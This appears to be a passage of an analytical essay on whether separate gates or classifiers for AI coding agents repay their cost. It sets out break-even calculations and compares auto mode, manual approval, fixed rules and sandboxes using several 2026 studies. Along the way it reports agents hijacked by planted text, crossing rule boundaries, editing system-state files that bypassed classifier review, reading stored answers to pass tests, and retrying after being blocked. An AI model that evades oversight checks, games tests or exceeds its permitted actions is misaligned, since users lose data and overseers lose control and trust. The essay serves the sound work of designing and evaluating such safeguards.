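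Better instructions did little to improve Wahi's model judges. In a separate exercise, he tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 code directories closer to reference scores. He revised the instructions four times, tightening the definitions and adding rules and verification steps, but exact agreement fell slightly, to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement to 51.9%. This is one engineer's report on his own systems, based on single runs, and a model produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. Anthropic similarly failed to correct its classifier's errors about consent when it changed the prompt.

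Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent could pass. The first arose by accident, when one of 47 contract tests required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that scored 47 out of 47 must have passed that test, and they had read the answers from stored files. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. Developers could test a gate similarly by randomly assigning opposite labels to two identical requests. A gate that kept matching the labels would have to have access to them.

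Flattery doesn't affect fixed checks, but they catch only the problems their designers anticipated. Wahi's checks also rejected more than two edits at a time, although the system's own guidance allowed up to four. He admits that the Teacher is a model judge with the same faults as the judges he criticises. He responds by limiting the effects of its mistakes, and I think gates should be designed with the same aim.

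*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) puts human adjudication at the top of a society of agents with different owners. The agents write working rules as smart contracts (programs on a shared public ledger), and ordinary software carries out the work within those rules. Every agent is traceable to a human owner, who receives its rewards and penalties. Only humans can change the foundational rules. If the human adjudicators fail to act on a warning, software freezes the suspect work. This reverses the order in auto mode, where the person is the fallback for the software.

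Penalizing owners for their agents' misconduct resembles Alchian and Demsetz's solution, because the penalty falls on the person who could have supervised the agent. But the design also relies on "clerk" agents that register members, coordinate debate, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. Fixed limits and human adjudication constrain the clerks, but Ruan and Zhang leave a full analysis of hostile clerks to future work, so part of the checking still depends on the assumption that clerks won't turn hostile.

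## When is a separate interpreter worth its costs?

A gate that misses 17% of dangerous actions can still be a good choice if the alternatives miss more. Without a gate, a developer can let the agent interpret its own rules, ask the user to approve each action, write fixed rules, or confine the agent to a sandbox. All of these also fail sometimes, and some cause more delay.

### How costly must a dangerous action be?

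Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions reaching a gate is dangerous. As in Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Each false block wastes one minute, and each review delays the agent by 0.05 minutes, or three seconds. Over 1,000 actions, the reviews take 50 minutes and the false blocks waste another 4. The gate stops 0.83 dangerous actions on average, so it pays for itself if the average dangerous action costs more than:

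**(50 + 4) ÷ 0.83 = 65 minutes of work**

The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Loss per dangerous action at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 65 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 650 minutes (about 11 hours) |

Losing a branch that holds a week of a colleague's work wastes far more than 65 minutes, while overwriting a scratch file wastes far less. Developers have to estimate what share of their own agents' actions are dangerous.

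Delay makes up most of the overhead, and it matters less if the user does something else while the agent works. If a minute of delay takes up only a tenth of a minute of the user's time, the break-even point falls from 65 minutes to about 11.

Reviewing fewer actions helps even more. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer. If a gate reviewed 72 actions out of 1,000 and the dangerous one was always among them, it would break even at 4.7 minutes. But the gate can't stop a dangerous action it doesn't review.

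### When the agent interprets its own rules

The simplest alternative to a separate interpreter is to tell the agent to ask before it does anything dangerous. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave that instruction to three language models and had each rule five times on 150 proposed operations. The models permitted the operation in 349 of 447 usable answers about dangerous operations (78.1%). A model's five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

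In Jing's headline figures, including the 78.1%, a request for approval counts as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone will approve its own request, so they describe an unsupervised agent. One of the models never refused anything, but it asked for approval in about a third of its answers, as its instructions required. The models were also judging a list of cases rather than working on a task, so the test doesn't measure the pressure to finish that motivates separating interpretation from action.

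Some agents follow written rules without having to be blocked. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents worked under a shared rules file while a gate guarded the forbidden routes. The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked them each time. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an open-source agent, running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 steps.

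Resistance to hijacking varies just as much. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which planted text tried to turn an agent against its user. Against recent Claude models, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without a gate and never with auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19.03% of the time without a gate and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review. Auto-review therefore prevented many more attacks, although fewer succeeded under auto mode. Anthropic paid for the test, and the ranking may not last because OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

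*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. A system called YoloFS showed the agent what had changed after each command and left it to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks. The agent undid nothing in 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

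Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in a container that it can restore, shows the effects to a separate model, and keeps the changes only if that model approves. With both systems running inside Claude Code, Caper left harm in 6.9% of the tasks. The two judges saw the same file changes, so missing information about the files doesn't explain the gap. But Caper's judge also decides before the changes become permanent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of using a different judge.

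### When a person approves every command

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers also shows that a person adds little to a gate. Auto mode blocked 937 of the planted dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused 143 (13.6%). The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Their refusal rate fell over a session, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

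Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so a tester who checked every command after auto mode would have added 0.6 percentage points. If approving a prompt takes five seconds, approving 1,000 takes 83 minutes. With one dangerous action in 1,000 and a 13.6% catch rate, approving every action by hand breaks even at about 610 minutes per dangerous action. A gate that catches 89% breaks even at about 61 minutes.

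The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for a classifier to judge than a request like "clean up old branches". The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people can't keep approving actions carefully, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacking.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

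This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

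People do seem to pay attention to some requests for approval. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the two rates don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that human review works better on a few important decisions than on hundreds of commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

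### An independent test on ambiguous requests

The least favourable figures for auto mode come from Ji and colleagues, who built the AmPermBench benchmark. Its 128 prompts cover four maintenance tasks: cancelling jobs, cleaning up stored files, restarting services and deleting branches. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but may leave open which items the user means. The researchers decided in advance which items the agent had permission to touch. A language model then labelled each of the 253 actions that changed something, and human annotators agreed closely with its labels on a sample of 50.

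The first row of the table gives the overall result. The counts in the other two rows follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

More than a third of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review, and in these tasks some project files recorded the state of the system. When an agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files instead. Ji and colleagues say the agents were using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade review.

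The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It rarely flagged a command that deleted one precisely named branch, even if the branch was outside the user's authority, but it scrutinised commands that deleted several at once. Ji and colleagues suggest that it responds to the size of an operation without checking whether the user authorised each target. That check would require information about the environment, which the classifier mostly didn't receive under the design at the time.

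As Ji and colleagues acknowledge, their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their prompts were deliberately ambiguous and their environments were synthetic. They tested one model in April 2026, with one run per prompt. Anthropic has since changed the classifier and given it more facts about the environment. An updated test would be valuable, particularly for the file edits.

Even a classifier that performs this poorly could save time. Under the earlier assumptions, reviewing the 160 actions would take 8 minutes and the 22 false blocks would waste another 22. The classifier stopped 27 unsafe actions, so it would save time overall if each of those would otherwise have wasted more than 1.1 minutes. This threshold is low because unsafe actions were so common in this test, even though the classifier stopped fewer than a third of the unsafe actions it reviewed. But it raised the share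 of tasks that agents completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%, or about four more tasks out of 128. For requests this vague, asking the user which items to delete would probably help more than either reader's guess.

### Fixed rules and sandboxes

Jing's main experiment tests fixed rules with and without a sandbox. The design is inspired by imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. A planner proposes an action, a gate decides on it using 17 written rules and no language model, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

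The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, adding safeguards along the way. The table shows four of these versions and leaves out five disguised attacks that could not have run under any version.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
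|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full architecture, no sandbox | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full architecture with sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. It might also have stopped many of the attacks that the other safeguards caught first, so the credit each safeguard gets depends on the order in which Jing added them. In a separate comparison on the real sandbox, switching it off allowed 45 of 88 attacks to run that it had refused. Crediting the whole improvement to the separation of roles would be a serious mistake.

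One version added a check that a file still had the contents the gate had approved. This made no difference against the disguised attacks, but it raised the share of approval-misuse cases blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. A separate interpreter needs this kind of check because its verdict is of little use if the agent can change the action afterwards.

The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The gate allowed work in the project folder and in a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory. Some harmless tasks therefore passed the gate but failed when the executor tried to run them. Jing first counted 11 refusals out of 54, then removed five that came from an error in modelling the sandbox. The remaining six (11.1%) occurred because the two boundaries don't match, and developers could reduce that rate by aligning them.

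The 7.7% figure has limits too. Jing, a single researcher, used one Windows machine and calculated the figure from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but none were the five the model had predicted. The 7.7% also covers only disguised attacks. Jing reports a false-allow rate of 23.0% for the same system, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations, again counting requests for approval as permission.

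Wu and colleagues compared more of the alternatives on the same 682 tasks, each containing a trap such as a leaked credential or deleted data. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval, 15.0% with fixed rules backed by a language model, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The auto mode runs used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they test Anthropic's design rather than its usual product.

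Caper also reduced the share of tasks that the agent finished safely, from 57.4% to 48.6%. It prevented 13 harmful outcomes for every 9 safe completions it lost, which is worthwhile if a harmful outcome does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a safely finished task does good. The trade-off would be different in ordinary work, which contains far fewer traps.

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox does this without interpreting the user's request, so persuasion can't change what it blocks. But it also can't determine whether "clean up" includes the shared server. It can only block the deletion outright, which prevents the agent from helping a user who does want a shared branch deleted.

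### An agent may behave differently once it meets a gate

The break-even figures assume that an agent stops pursuing an action once the gate blocks it. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that developers can't check this assumption using records of agents working without a gate.

The proof uses two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing stops them, so a gate has the same error rates on both agents' actions. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Keeping the second agent safe takes more blocks, but records of the agents running without a gate don't distinguish it from the first.

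Suppose a gate misses 17% of dangerous actions. It stops 83% of them if the agent gives up after a block, but only 57% if the agent makes up to three independent tries. Retrying raises the break-even from 65 minutes to about 94, before counting the extra reviews.

Ray also ran a small model as an agent for 949 simulated episodes per condition. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate and in 4 with a strict one, but the strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and barely affected task success, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

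In another 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what agents do next. That is plausible, but Jing found that language models also vary from run to run, so some of these attacks may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the gate. Running each condition several times would show how many.

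Developers should measure a gate by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the harm done and the work finished. Error rates on a fixed list of actions help developers choose between classifiers, but they don't show how an agent will respond when the gate refuses an action.

### Which actions merit separate review?

The break-even calculation also works for a single kind of action. Let *p* be the share of those actions that are dangerous and *H* the average loss from a dangerous one, in minutes. With the same delay and error rates as before, review pays when:

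***p* × *H* > 0.065 minutes**

This is an expected loss of about four seconds per action. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, sort unnecessary tool calls by whether anyone can undo them and whether they affect other people. The table applies the formula to the four resulting categories, using losses invented for illustration.

| Kind of action | Example | Assumed loss if dangerous | Review pays if more than this share are dangerous |
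|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | Reading the wrong file | 1 minute | 1 in 15 |
| Reversible, affects others | Restarting a shared test service | 15 minutes | 1 in 230 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | Discarding unsaved work | 4 hours | 1 in 3,700 |
| Irreversible, affects others | Deleting a colleague's branch | 40 hours | 1 in 37,000 |

Reviewing every deletion on a shared server is worthwhile even if almost all are harmless, but it would usually waste time to review every file the agent reads. Whether an action is reviewed has to depend on what it does, not on which tool performs it. The file edits in AmPermBench looked reversible and local, but some changed the state of a running system.

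Even a large expected loss doesn't justify a separate interpreter if something simpler would prevent it. A fixed rule is better for an action that is always forbidden, such as deleting the main branch, because there is nothing to interpret. If the agent can do its work inside a sandbox, or a backup makes the action reversible, the remaining loss may be too small to justify review.

The interpreter also needs evidence that separates good actions from bad ones. Wu and colleagues paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without a report of what the command had done, and 1.0% with the report. Ray's theory explains why stricter instructions can't fix this. The available information sets a minimum rate of false blocks at each miss rate, and no rule or combination of models can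 go below that minimum without more information.

Finally, the gate has to act before the harm occurs, and Ray shows that some rules can't be enforced this way. A gate can enforce a daily limit on an agent's payments by refusing any payment that would exceed it. But if the rule is that every payment must eventually be confirmed, the gate has to decide before the confirmation could arrive, and it can't reverse a payment once it's made, so compliance has to be reviewed afterward.

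Deleting old branches from a shared server meets all of these conditions. The deletion may be impossible to undo, it affects other people, and a fixed rule would block deletions that users want. Software can check whether the main project already contains a branch's changes, so the interpreter only has to judge what the user meant by "clean up". If that is unclear, it can prompt the user to clarify. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, replacing refusals with questions would result in about four unnecessary questions per 1,000 reviewed actions, few enough for the user to read each one properly.
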